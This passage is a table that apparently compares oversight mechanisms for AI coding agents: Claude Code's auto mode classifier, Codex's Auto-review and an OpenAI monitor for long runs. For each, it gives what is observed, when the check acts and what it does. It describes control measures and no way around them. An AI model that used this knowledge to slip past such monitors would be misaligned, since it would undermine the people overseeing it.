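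| Claude Code's auto mode | A separate classifier | User messages and Claude's tool calls | A count of blocked actions | Before an action it reviews | Block the action, return to the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex's Auto-review | A separate reviewing model | User messages, visible updates, tool calls and outputs | Unstated | Before an action goes beyond the sandbox | Approve or deny the action |
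| OpenAI's monitor for long internal runs | A separate monitor | The run as it develops | The run so far | During the run | Pause the run and alert the user |
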